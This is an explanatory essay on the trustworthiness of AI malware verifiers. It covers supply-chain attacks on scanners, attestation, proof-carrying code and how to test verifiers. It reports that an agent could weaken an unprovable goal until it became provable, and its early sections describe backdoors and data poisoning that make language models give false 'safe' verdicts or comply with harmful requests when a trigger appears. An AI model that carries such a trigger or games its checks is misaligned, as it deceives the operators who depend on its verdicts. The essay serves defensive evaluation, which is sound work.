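Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that for some simple models a dishonest trainer can plant hidden behaviour by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, even while using the agreed program and data. The customer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the trainer used them. That works when the customer is only renting computing power, but it is much harder when the customer also depends on the supplier's expertise.

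### Hidden behaviour planted in training

A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A verifier with a backdoor could judge ordinary packages well but call any package with the trigger safe. If it misses 10% of ordinary malware, a test will show a miss rate of 10% because the test collection won't contain the trigger, even though the verifier could miss all of the attacker's own packages.

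Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about how well a backdoor can be hidden. The broader one applies to any classifier, but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer builds in a check for a digital signature, and the classifier changes its answer when an input carries a valid one. A tester without the signing key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, unless they can break the signature scheme. Most customers of a commercial verifier have the same limited access as this tester.

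The other result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it relies on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. It also covers only certain simple networks, so it doesn't show that a large language model can contain a backdoor that nobody could find in its weights. Both results assume that the trainer is dishonest, but a more common worry is that an outsider gets misleading text into an honest trainer's data.

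An outsider may not need much text to plant a hidden behavior in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others, describes training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

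Gibberish is easy to notice, unlike a false "safe" verdict. A verifier's developer would also train the model further before using it, which could weaken a planted trigger. In another of the study's experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. But the researchers also planted a trigger during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, and it made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. This is closer to a false verdict, because the trigger reverses a decision. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data. A verifier trained on public packages and skills may be particularly exposed, since attackers can upload those.

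The closest test of a poisoned verifier is *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025), which used invented security alerts instead of packages. Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned two small models on alerts labelled malicious or benign. For the poisoned versions, they added malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them benign.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts called benign |
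|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned** | 18.0% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, clean data** | 96% | 20% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data** | 82.7% | 100% |
| **Qwen3 4B, not fine-tuned** | 17.3% | 0% |
| **Qwen3 4B, clean data** | 86% | 71% |
| **Qwen3 4B, poisoned data** | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned models that Karlsen and Eilertsen describe as having a perfect, reliable backdoor may simply have learned to call every alert benign. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score about as well as the poisoned ones. Qwen scored 17.3% before fine-tuning and 82.7% after poisoning, which add up to exactly 100%, as they would if it had switched from calling every alert malicious to calling every alert benign. The paper doesn't report how the poisoned models classified malicious alerts from other users, which would settle the question. The experiment shows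 that mislabelled data can ruin a small model, but it is weak evidence for a blind spot limited to one user.

Later work is more encouraging for defenders. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. The training program has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

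Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was chosen to be very hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that a supplier writes directly into the weights or plants by choosing the random numbers.

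The defender also needs the verifier's weights and examples of the trigger. For some simple triggers, an existing search method found enough examples using the model alone, but it searched for inputs that produced a distinctive planted sentence. A backdoored verifier would answer "safe", as it does for most packages, so a triggered verdict would look like any other. The defender may get examples only after an attack, when investigators can collect the malware that the verifier passed.

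### Security scanners that attackers compromised in 2026

Attackers can tamper with a scanner without access to its training. Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, looks for security problems in software and often runs automatically on build machines. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so projects that referred to an existing version by one of those labels received new, malicious code.

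The altered component stole passwords and access keys, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier intrusion but had missed some. Aqua contained the 19 March attack within about three hours, but the attackers returned three days later.

Checkmarx, another supplier of scanners, believes attackers obtained its credentials through the Trivy compromise (Checkmarx, 2026). Malicious versions of its tools appeared in March, April and May. One affected tool was the component that runs KICS, its scanner for configuration files. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that attackers hijacked 35 of the component's version labels for about four hours on 23 March. Two scanners from different companies can therefore fail together when one company uses the other's software, even if the scanners reach their verdicts independently.

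*Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign*, a warning from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), lists malicious versions of LiteLLM as part of the campaign. Developers use LiteLLM to send requests to AI models, so an AI verifier could depend on it. An attacker who controls such a program could change the evidence before the model reads it, or change the verdict afterwards, even though the model itself works normally.

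Attackers have also targeted antivirus programs. SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack* describes how attackers used an official eScan update server to send out malware. Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026) adds that the update, distributed on 20 January, stopped the antivirus from working as intended and blocked further updates, so the supplier couldn't count on its usual update channel to repair the damage.

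In November, about 2,950 web hosting servers installed a malicious update of the security program cPGuard within little more than an hour. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the update ran with full control of each server and collected password hashes and access keys. OPSShield, the supplier, said that about ten hours passed between the attacker's first probe and the malicious update, and attributed such speed to AI tools. It did not yet know how the attacker got the key for uploading updates.

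None of these accounts describes an attacker changing an AI model's verdicts. The attackers wanted passwords, and scanners were useful to them because scanners run on many machines with wide access, so Coffee's lesson is useful here. An operator can run the verifier in isolation, with permission to read the artefact and return a verdict but no access to passwords or other machines. A compromised verifier could still admit malware, but it couldn't steal much itself.

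A three-day wait would have avoided the cPGuard update, but security programs need information about new malware quickly. If the supplier delivers malware lists separately from program updates, an operator could accept the lists at once and delay the updates.

### Silent changes and the supplier's interests

The name of a commercial AI model can work like one of Trivy's version labels, because the supplier decides which model the name refers to. Even a well-intentioned replacement that is better on average may miss a kind of malware that the old model caught. The old error rates may then no longer apply, as with ClawHub's change of scanners. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, though they eventually withdraw them. Operators can also regularly run the model on a private set of labelled packages to see whether its verdicts have changed.

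The supplier may also benefit from certain verdicts. A company that sells scanners gains customers when it reports a lot of malware. A marketplace loses listings when its verifier is strict, and an AI company may have to judge add-ons that compete with its own. These incentives can bias results even if the supplier is honest, because it sets the thresholds and decides which figures to publish.

Checkmarx's notices about its own break-in show why outside accounts help. Checkmarx told customers that the malicious files had not replaced earlier safe versions. Wiz, however, had found that in March the hijacked KICS labels delivered malware to anyone who relied on them. Both statements may be true, because Checkmarx first made its statement about the April attack. But a customer who read only Checkmarx's summary could have concluded that an old version label had been safe all along. Wiz also sells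 security products, so it has a commercial interest too, though a different one from Checkmarx's.

### Judging code from the same model

When coding agents write software, an AI verifier may have to judge code written by its own underlying model or a closely related one. There is reason to expect it to be too lenient, since Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that models grading answers favour models that make similar mistakes. A model that introduced a security flaw because it misunderstood something may also overlook the flaw in review because of the same misunderstanding.

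Those experiments used questions with known answers. Malware is different because its harm is deliberate and the model that wrote it may have learned the pattern well, so a verifier could conceivably be better at spotting malware written by the model it runs on. The studies of package and skill verifiers don't show whether this is true, because they did not break down verdicts by which model wrote the software.

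One way to measure the bias is to have models X and Y each write malicious packages that do the same things, then have each model judge all of the packages. The miss rates in the table are invented.

| | Malware written by X | Malware written by Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed by X** | 14% | 8% |
| **Missed by Y** | 9% | 7% |

Model X misses six percentage points more of its own malware than of model Y's. Y also misses two points more of X's malware than of its own, so X's malware may be harder to detect, which would explain two of the six points. The other four are evidence that the verdict depends on whether the same model wrote and judged the code. The test also needs harmless packages. If X wrongly rejects fewer of its own harmless packages than of Y's, it is more lenient towards its own code in general. If not, it probably fails to recognise certain kinds of malware.

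Until somebody runs such a test, an operator can choose a verifier from a different model family than its developers' coding agents. The benefit may be small, because errors correlate strongly between families.

### Confirming which model ran on which input

To dispute a verdict, a user has to know what produced it. If the model's weights are public, the operator can publish hashes of the weights, the prompt and the evidence builder. For a closed model, a dated version name is usually the best available, and the user has to trust the supplier not to change the model behind it. The Trivy attack, in which attackers redirected labels, is a reason to prefer hashes. GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges beside the redirected labels, possibly because the attackers had locked them after redirecting them.

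The verifier can also issue a signed record of each verdict, with the hashes of the artefact and the evidence, the model version, the settings and the time. The signature prevents the supplier from later denying or rewriting the record, but the supplier could still name one model in the record and run a cheaper one.

An independent party could check a supplier's verdicts by running the named model again on the same evidence. One different verdict proves little, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. But if repeated runs of the named model disagree in 5% of cases, about five of 100 recorded verdicts should differ from a new run. If 20 differ, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the supplier probably used another model, prompt or set of evidence.

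A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip, lets a user confirm which program ran without having to run it again. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how it works. The chip isolates or encrypts the area's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The chip also records the hashes of programs as they load, then signs a report of these hashes, called an attestation. The signing key traces back to a secret built into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the key. A user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program that should be running.

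For a verifier, the hashes have to cover the model's weights and the prompt as well as the surrounding program. The program must also add the artefact's hash to each verdict, because the chip's record of what it loaded doesn't include files that arrive later. Gloria Z gives the example of an assistant that runs in a protected area but sends its prompts to an outside company's model, which the protection doesn't cover. If a verifier did this, its attestation would be valid but wouldn't show which model gave the verdict.

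Large models need several processors, and attestation is less mature on the graphics chips that run them than on ordinary processors. The user must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with the approach is that the hardware is hard to audit, which repeats Thompson's regress at the hardware level. Attestation also can't show that a verdict is right. A model with a backdoor has the same hash every time, so the chip will still confirm that it ran.

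### An auditor in a box

Attestation could help two parties that distrust each other. Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier's program is malicious, but the supplier won't reveal its source code. The two could use an "auditor in a box", an open model in a trusted execution environment that both can check:

1. They agree on a plan that fixes the model, the prompts, any other code and the permitted output, and both sign it.
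2. The supplier checks the attestation and sends the source code, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.
3. The model examines the source code, and the box releases only the agreed output, such as "malicious" or "not malicious".

The customer doesn't see the source code, and the supplier can't alter the verdict. If the plan limits the output to a single yes or no, a run can reveal very little else, even if the model misbehaves. If the verdict is "malicious", the supplier can appeal by submitting an explanation or a corrected file, which the box examines under prompts that both parties have signed. An honest supplier often has evidence that would correct a false reject, though the model may fail to accept it. Appeals don't correct false accepts, because a supplier whose malware has passed has no reason to appeal.

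Both parties can easily inspect an open model, but the supplier can also test a private copy to learn what it misses. The plan could name several models and have the box pick one at random, which makes it harder for the supplier to prepare unless the models share weaknesses.

The verdict also covers only the files the box receives. The supplier could submit harmless source code and deliver a different program, so the output should include a hash of the exact version the customer will install. If the customer receives a compiled program, the box would have to compile the source code itself, with a compiler that both parties trust. The supplier could also submit slightly different versions until one passed and show the customer only that verdict. The box can guard against this by reporting every run to both parties.

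## Replacing judgement with proofs that a small program can check

Both parties who use an auditor in a box still depend on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong even when they know exactly which model ran. Proof-carrying code doesn't need that judgement, but it works only for properties that somebody can define exactly. The supplier sends a program with a mathematical proof that it has the property, and the customer's machine checks the proof. Necula and Lee described the idea in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for programs that run inside the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. Necula worked out the details in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

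### How proof-carrying code works

The machine that will run the program is the host, and whoever supplies the program is the producer. The method has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each.
2. The producer writes the program and adds invariants, which are facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point, such as the start of a loop.
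3. A simple procedure combines the program, the invariants and the policy into one logical statement, the verification condition. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The producer proves the statement and sends the program, the invariants and the proof.
5. The host works out the verification condition again from the program it received, then checks that every step of the proof follows from an accepted rule. If so, it runs the program. If not, it rejects it.

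Suppose a program owns memory cells 0 to 99, and the policy forbids it to write anywhere else. The program sets i to 0. As long as i is less than 100, it writes a zero to cell i and adds 1 to i. The producer supplies the invariant that i is at least 0 at the start of each round. The verification condition then has three parts:

- 0 ≥ 0, so the invariant holds when the loop begins.
- If i ≥ 0 and i < 100, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 99, so every write lands in the program's own memory.
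- If i ≥ 0 and i < 100, then i + 1 ≥ 0, so the invariant still holds in the next round.

Each part has a short proof. Suppose the producer mistypes 100 as 101 in the program. The second part becomes "if i ≥ 0 and i < 101, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 99", which is false when i is 100. No valid proof of it exists, so a sound checker will reject any proof the producer sends. The proof for the correct program will also fail, because the host derives the condition from the program it received. Necula points out that altering the program or the proof in transit will usually cause a rejection, and that if the altered pair still passes, the new program also obeys the policy.

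Because the host checks the proof before running the program, it doesn't have to check each memory access as the program runs. Necula and Lee used this for packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Their filters, handwritten in assembly language, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a restricted language that the kernel interpreted. But Necula doubted that proving programs directly would work for software of realistic size, and hoped that compilers could produce the proofs instead.

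### Who has to be right

A language model can write the proof. If it makes a mistake, the checker finds a step that doesn't follow, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". If a model judges packages directly instead, a mistake can let malware in.

Checking proofs avoids several of the problems with AI verifiers. A reassuring comment in the code has no effect because the checker ignores comments. A sound checker also rejects false proofs, even those from a model with a planted backdoor. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker, because a false statement has no valid proof. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the producer has to find the proof and the gate can reject programs that come without one.

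All of this depends on the checker and the policy being sound. The checker can be small enough for people to read, unlike a model with billions of weights. Necula estimated that a simple version of the core algorithm would take a couple of pages of code. The checker still needs a compiler and a processor, so Thompson's regress doesn't end here, but there is much less to trust.

Even well-studied checkers have flaws. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, and recommends further tests before anyone believes an AI-written proof. An AI that tries thousands of variants until one passes might find such a bug without anyone intending it to.

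### Java and Linux

Two widely used systems check code before running it, mostly without a supplied proof. Java programs usually arrive as bytecode, instructions for a simulated computer. Java's verifier checks, among other things, that a program never treats a number as a memory reference and never jumps to an invalid place. Newer Java files also list the types of data to expect at certain points in the program, and these lists serve much the same purpose as Necula's invariants.

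Linux's eBPF verifier has a similar task. eBPF lets users add small programs to a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the verifier follows every path through a program and accepts it only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and always finishes.

Both verifiers have let unsafe code through. In 2012 Oracle fixed a flaw in Java's bytecode verification (CVE-2012-1723) that let a specially made program escape Java's restrictions, and criminals used it in attacks. The eBPF verifier miscalculated the values that a 32-bit operation could produce (CVE-2020-8835), so programs it accepted could read and write kernel memory outside their limits. A contestant at the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking competition used this flaw to take full control of a Linux machine.

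The eBPF verifier also rejects safe programs. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that writes two records into an area of 800 bytes. The first record takes up n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte n and may use the remaining 800 − n bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately, each with a range of 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

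Two research projects, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, use Necula's idea to fix this. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, it accepts a proof from outside the kernel. The proof for the two records has 33 steps and fits in 852 bytes. Its central step is that n + (800 − n) = 800.

This makes the kernel's proof checker critical. BCF's checker, about 5,000 lines of C, was unsound. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some kinds of step it accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. The researchers forged proofs that it accepted, so an attacker could have got an unsafe program into the kernel.

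They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the unsafe case is impossible. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. Users of Keel still have to trust the C compiler and the part of the eBPF verifier that generates the statements to be proved.

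### AI-written proofs about ordinary software

Until recently, proofs about real programs took experts years. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described it as surprisingly good at many difficult proof steps but said it still needed a human project manager. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models exact specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools fill in much of the proof automatically. Most of the benchmark's tasks were small compared with the programs that AI agents have handled since.

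Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues verified parts of a compression library that many Linux systems use (*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, 2026). Anthropic and the company Theorem worked on 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal.

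| Software | Lines of proof | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| **xv6 (6,657 lines of code)** | 1.6 million | The kernel protects itself from the programs it runs, and several commands print only what they should |
| **lzma_decode, the largest function verified in liblzma (338 lines)** | 183,268 | The function uses memory safely, and any result it returns is correct |
| **123 open-source libraries** | About 180 million | 239 test programs don't crash on any input under 64 MB |
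| **A test program using Signal's library** | About 6.5 million | Messages stay confidential and authentic under stated assumptions |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of code. Nobody has to read them, because a program checks them. The work on xv6 took 102 days, including building the underlying method, and the proofs about Signal took four weeks.

The attempts also uncovered bugs in the software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 in xv6. In the work on the 123 libraries, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). In fuzzing, a program feeds the software huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the existing fuzz tests into exact statements for Claude to prove. This saved people from writing a specification for each library, but it limited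 the proofs to what the tests covered.

People still did much of the work of deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to their agents were about three times as long as their paper. In the liblzma project, an agent that found a goal unprovable had to propose a correction and wait for human approval. Otherwise, it could have weakened the goal until it became provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. The checker rejects a mistaken proof, but it can accept the wrong program if the specification is mistaken.

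### A formal policy is not the same as harmlessness

The credential stealer in agent-framework probably never wrote outside its own memory, because it could read the passwords by requesting them from the operating system, as legitimate programs do. The policy in the toy example would therefore have allowed it to run.

In 2024 it emerged that somebody had put a backdoor in xz, the software package that includes liblzma. Shlyakhtun and colleagues note that the attack used the release and build process, not a memory error. Their liblzma proofs are useful against flaws that an outsider could exploit, but proofs of this kind would not have exposed the backdoor.

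A stricter policy could forbid programs from using the network or opening files, which would exclude most password theft. But it would also exclude every backup program, and permitted actions can still do damage. A package that generates encryption keys needs no network access, yet its author could make the keys predictable and later read its users' messages. To rule this out, the policy would have to define a good key, as well as correct behaviour for anything else in the package that the author might sabotage. No general definition of "harmless" covers every case, because harm depends on what the user wants and has agreed to.

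A correct policy can still leave out something important. Under the xv6 theorem, users can run unverified programs in a sandbox, where the programs can't damage the kernel. Such a program can still print anything on the screen, including a fake password prompt. The theorem also doesn't rule out data leaking from one program to another.

### The machine in the proof and the machine on the desk

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model of the program and the computer. Necula ignored overflow in Standard ML, the programming language in his paper's main example. On most computers, a sum that is too large wraps around and can become negative. Suppose a program takes two numbers, a and b, that are each at least 0, checks that a + b is less than 100, and then writes to memory cell a + b. This is safe in ordinary arithmetic. On a real machine, two huge numbers could produce a negative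 sum, pass the check and make the program write outside its memory. A checker that used ordinary arithmetic would accept the proof that the program is safe, so Keel uses the computer's own arithmetic.

Official models can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard description of RISC-V, the processor design they used. The host must also do what the policy assumes. If the policy allowed the toy program 100 cells but the host provided only 90, the proof would be valid and the program would still overwrite somebody else's memory. Appel and Felten (2001) extended proof-carrying code to a wider range of policies and showed how to reason about whether the host meets the policy's assumptions.

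Many recent projects verify compiled programs, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. The liblzma proofs, by contrast, concern C source code. The researchers also had to restructure lzma_decode because their tools couldn't handle its original form. A gate could not apply that proof to the released library without evidence that the original and restructured versions behave alike.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the 123 libraries were compiled for a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Most servers and many laptops have x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, and its makers believe it is the first such proof to be published. Most packages on npm and PyPI contain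 JavaScript or Python, so a proof about them would also need a model of the language or of the program that runs it.

The label "formally verified" hides such differences. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to drop the label and specify which properties of which program they have proved. For example, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the Signal proofs cover one-to-one messages in a small test program, but not key generation or the whole library. A company that read only "Signal verified" could easily assume that the proofs cover more than this.

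### What a gate could ask for

Almost no software in registries comes with a proof, so a gate that required one would reject nearly everything. AI can reduce the work of writing proofs, but somebody also has to check them. Necula's proofs took very little time to check, whereas a single file in the liblzma project could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory, compared with npm's typical delay of five minutes. A gate would need compact proofs and a time limit like Keel's, which grows only in proportion to the size of the input. It should also set the policy to be proved, because a producer given that choice could prove something irrelevant.

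Some properties are exact enough to prove and still useful at a gate:

| Property | What a valid proof rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes only to its own memory** | Takeover through a memory overflow | Harmful use of ordinary functions |
| **Finishes within a set limit** | Endless loops that tie up the machine | Damage done before it finishes |
| **Uses no files and no network** | Direct theft or deletion of files | Deliberately wrong results |
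| **Never sends data from password files** | Direct theft of those passwords | Theft of data that the policy doesn't mention |

The last property is probably the hardest to prove for a large program, since the proof has to cover every function that handles the data.

The gate's own software may be the best place to start. An evidence builder regularly opens files from strangers, and a memory error in it could let a malicious file take over the gate. The gate's operator controls this code, rarely changes it and could feasibly prove that no input makes it write outside its memory. The decoders among the 123 libraries do similar work. A proof that a sandbox confines whatever runs inside it would also be valuable, because it would limit the harm from every false accept.

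Other questions still require judgement. No proof can establish that a hospital should have a penetration-testing tool, or that a user understood what a backup program would upload. Agent skills are especially hard to cover with proofs because their instructions are in ordinary language, and nobody has an exact model of what an AI agent will do after reading them. A gate could require proofs about a skill's scripts and the limits on the agent's permissions, but a person or a model would still have to judge the instructions.

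Proofs could reduce the number of packages an AI verifier has to judge. In the npm example, the verifier wrongly flags 297 harmless packages a day and admits 30 malicious ones. Suppose 20% of the harmless packages came with a proof that they use no files and no network, and the gate admitted those without running the verifier. False flags would fall to about 238 a day. But the gate would still admit 30 malicious packages, because authors whose malware needs files or the network would send no proof. Voluntary proofs therefore mainly benefit honest authors. To reduce false accepts as well, the gate would have to treat packages without a proof more strictly, for example by denying them network access until someone has reviewed them.

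## How to test a verifier, and how many samples it takes

Almost no software comes with a proof, so most gates will depend on a verifier's error rates, and somebody has to measure them. Nobody can test a claim such as "our scanner is 99% accurate", because it doesn't specify the software, the harms or the kind of error. A testable claim might be that, among new npm packages, the verifier misses fewer than 1% of those that steal passwords or destroy files and flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless ones. The test can then follow six steps:

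1. State the claim, with the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error.
2. Freeze everything that affects the verdict, including the model version, prompt, tools, evidence builder and threshold.
3. Collect samples that resemble the software in the claim and that the verifier's developers have not used.
4. Establish the reference labels without using the verifier.
5. Run the verifier once on these samples, and treat refusals and crashes as the gate would.
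6. Report both error rates, with intervals that show how much they could be off by chance.

Choosing the harms and the acceptable miss rate before testing matters because most suppliers want a good result. A supplier that sets the acceptable miss rate after seeing the results can always pass, and one that chooses the harms afterwards can leave out those its verifier missed.

### Freezing the verifier

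A model's name is often too vague to identify which version somebody tested. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 53 didn't give enough detail to identify the exact model. It also repeated an experiment on hate speech whose original report named only "GPT-4". One version from the GPT-4 series caught 82% of the hateful posts, another 62% and a third 41%. Open models vary too, because people often run compressed copies that need less memory. In another experiment, hostile prompts extracted a secret from CodeLlama in 18% of attempts, but from a heavily compressed copy in 70%. Neither task involved malware, but a verifier's miss rate could plausibly vary as much.

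The tester also has to control what the verifier can look up. If it can search the web while judging a package uploaded last March, it may find an article published after the upload that exposed the package.

Developers need one set of samples for choosing prompts and thresholds and another for the final test. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in each. In 73% of the papers, the researchers had at least partly relied on information they wouldn't have in practice, for example by using the test samples during development. Arp and colleagues recommend setting the test samples aside early and not using them until the final evaluation.

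Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 malicious packages, and every prompt has a true miss rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are independent, there is a 70% chance that the best prompt misses five packages or fewer. In that case, the developer would report a miss rate of 5% or less, at most half the true rate. Testing the winning prompt on 100 new packages would remove this bias.

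### Choosing the samples

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for testing malware classifiers:

- All training samples must be older than all test samples.
- The malicious and harmless samples must come from the same period.
- The test must contain a realistic share of malware.

A classifier should be tested on software newer than the software it was trained on. Drebin, a classifier for Android apps, had an F1 score of 0.85 on a random split of 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, but only 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones. A random split puts relatives of almost every kind of malware into the training data, so the classifier rarely meets anything new. The safe and malicious apps should also come from the same period, because otherwise the classifier may learn to distinguish old apps from new ones.

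Harmless and malicious samples should also come from the same places. Arp and colleagues trained and tested Drebin, a malware classifier, on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, and it caught 96% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google's store, it caught 85%. The web address of Google's store was one of the classifier's strongest signs that an app was harmless. A test of a package verifier could have a similar flaw if all the harmless samples came from well-known projects and all the malicious ones from new accounts.

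Recent studies add samples from after a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, to avoid malware the model has seen in training. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested IntelGuard, which gives a language model published threat reports for comparison, on 959 malicious PyPI packages that appeared at least six months after the model's cutoff. IntelGuard caught 98.75% of them. *MalTotal* (2026) reports slightly better results on older packages than on 260 newer ones, so memorised samples may have helped a little. *Trident* (2026) found similar sensitivity on Windows malware from 2026 and on an older collection. But the researchers could not collect harmless programs from 2026, so they could not check whether the false reject rate had changed.

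A recent date doesn't guarantee that a sample is new, because attackers reuse code. *PyFEX* (2026) started with 10,920 supposedly malicious PyPI packages and kept only 2,961 after removing mislabelled packages and those with identical structure. *CASHEWS* (2026) also removed repeated samples from the same campaign.

Testers should keep copies of their samples, because registries delete malware. npm replaces a deleted package with a harmless placeholder, and a verifier that correctly passed the placeholder would appear to have missed malware. Guo, Liu and colleagues had to remove 1,502 placeholders from a collection of 9,289 supposedly malicious versions (*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, 2026).

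The harmless samples should include software that looks suspicious, such as password managers, penetration-testing tools and programs with scrambled code. Guo and colleagues used 7,288 of the most downloaded npm packages and argued that this makes their false reject rates conservative, because popular packages are larger and set off more false alarms. Wyss and colleagues found the opposite for package updates. A tester can avoid relying on either view by sampling both popular and obscure software and reporting a false reject rate for each.

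Following the rule about realistic proportions takes a very large sample. In the spring 2025 data from Montaruli and colleagues, about one PyPI release in 425 was malicious. At that rate, a test with 1,000 malicious samples would need about 425,000 labeled releases. *CASHEWS* instead used 2,442 malicious and 2,442 harmless files. Equal numbers are fine for measuring sensitivity and the false reject rate, but the tester then has to calculate precision using a realistic base rate.

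### Establishing the right answers

The easiest way to label a large collection is to count how many antivirus scanners flag each file. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 3.2 million files this way in *EMBER2024*. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated scanners on VirusTotal flagged it and harmless if none did. For files they suspected were harmless, they used scans made at least 30 days after the file first appeared. The delay is useful because scanners improve, and the dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that no scanner had flagged at first.

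Many researchers have been less careful. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. In 104, the researchers checked each file's results only once, and in 50 they called a file malicious if even one scanner flagged it. Zhu and colleagues also rescanned 14,423 files with 65 scanners every day for over a year. More than half the changes in verdict reversed the next day, and some scanners' verdicts were strongly correlated.

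Scanner consensus also fails on malware that scanners miss, which is the malware that matters most for a test. *AndroTruth* (2025) instead takes its labels from experts' written reports on Android malware. No scanner had flagged some samples from the Gigabud family. A consensus rule would count those samples as harmless, so a verifier that caught them would lose points.

A tester can also run the software and see what it does. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in isolated environments with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed that 157 were malicious. These labels are reliable because it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a skill that sends a fake password to an undisclosed address.

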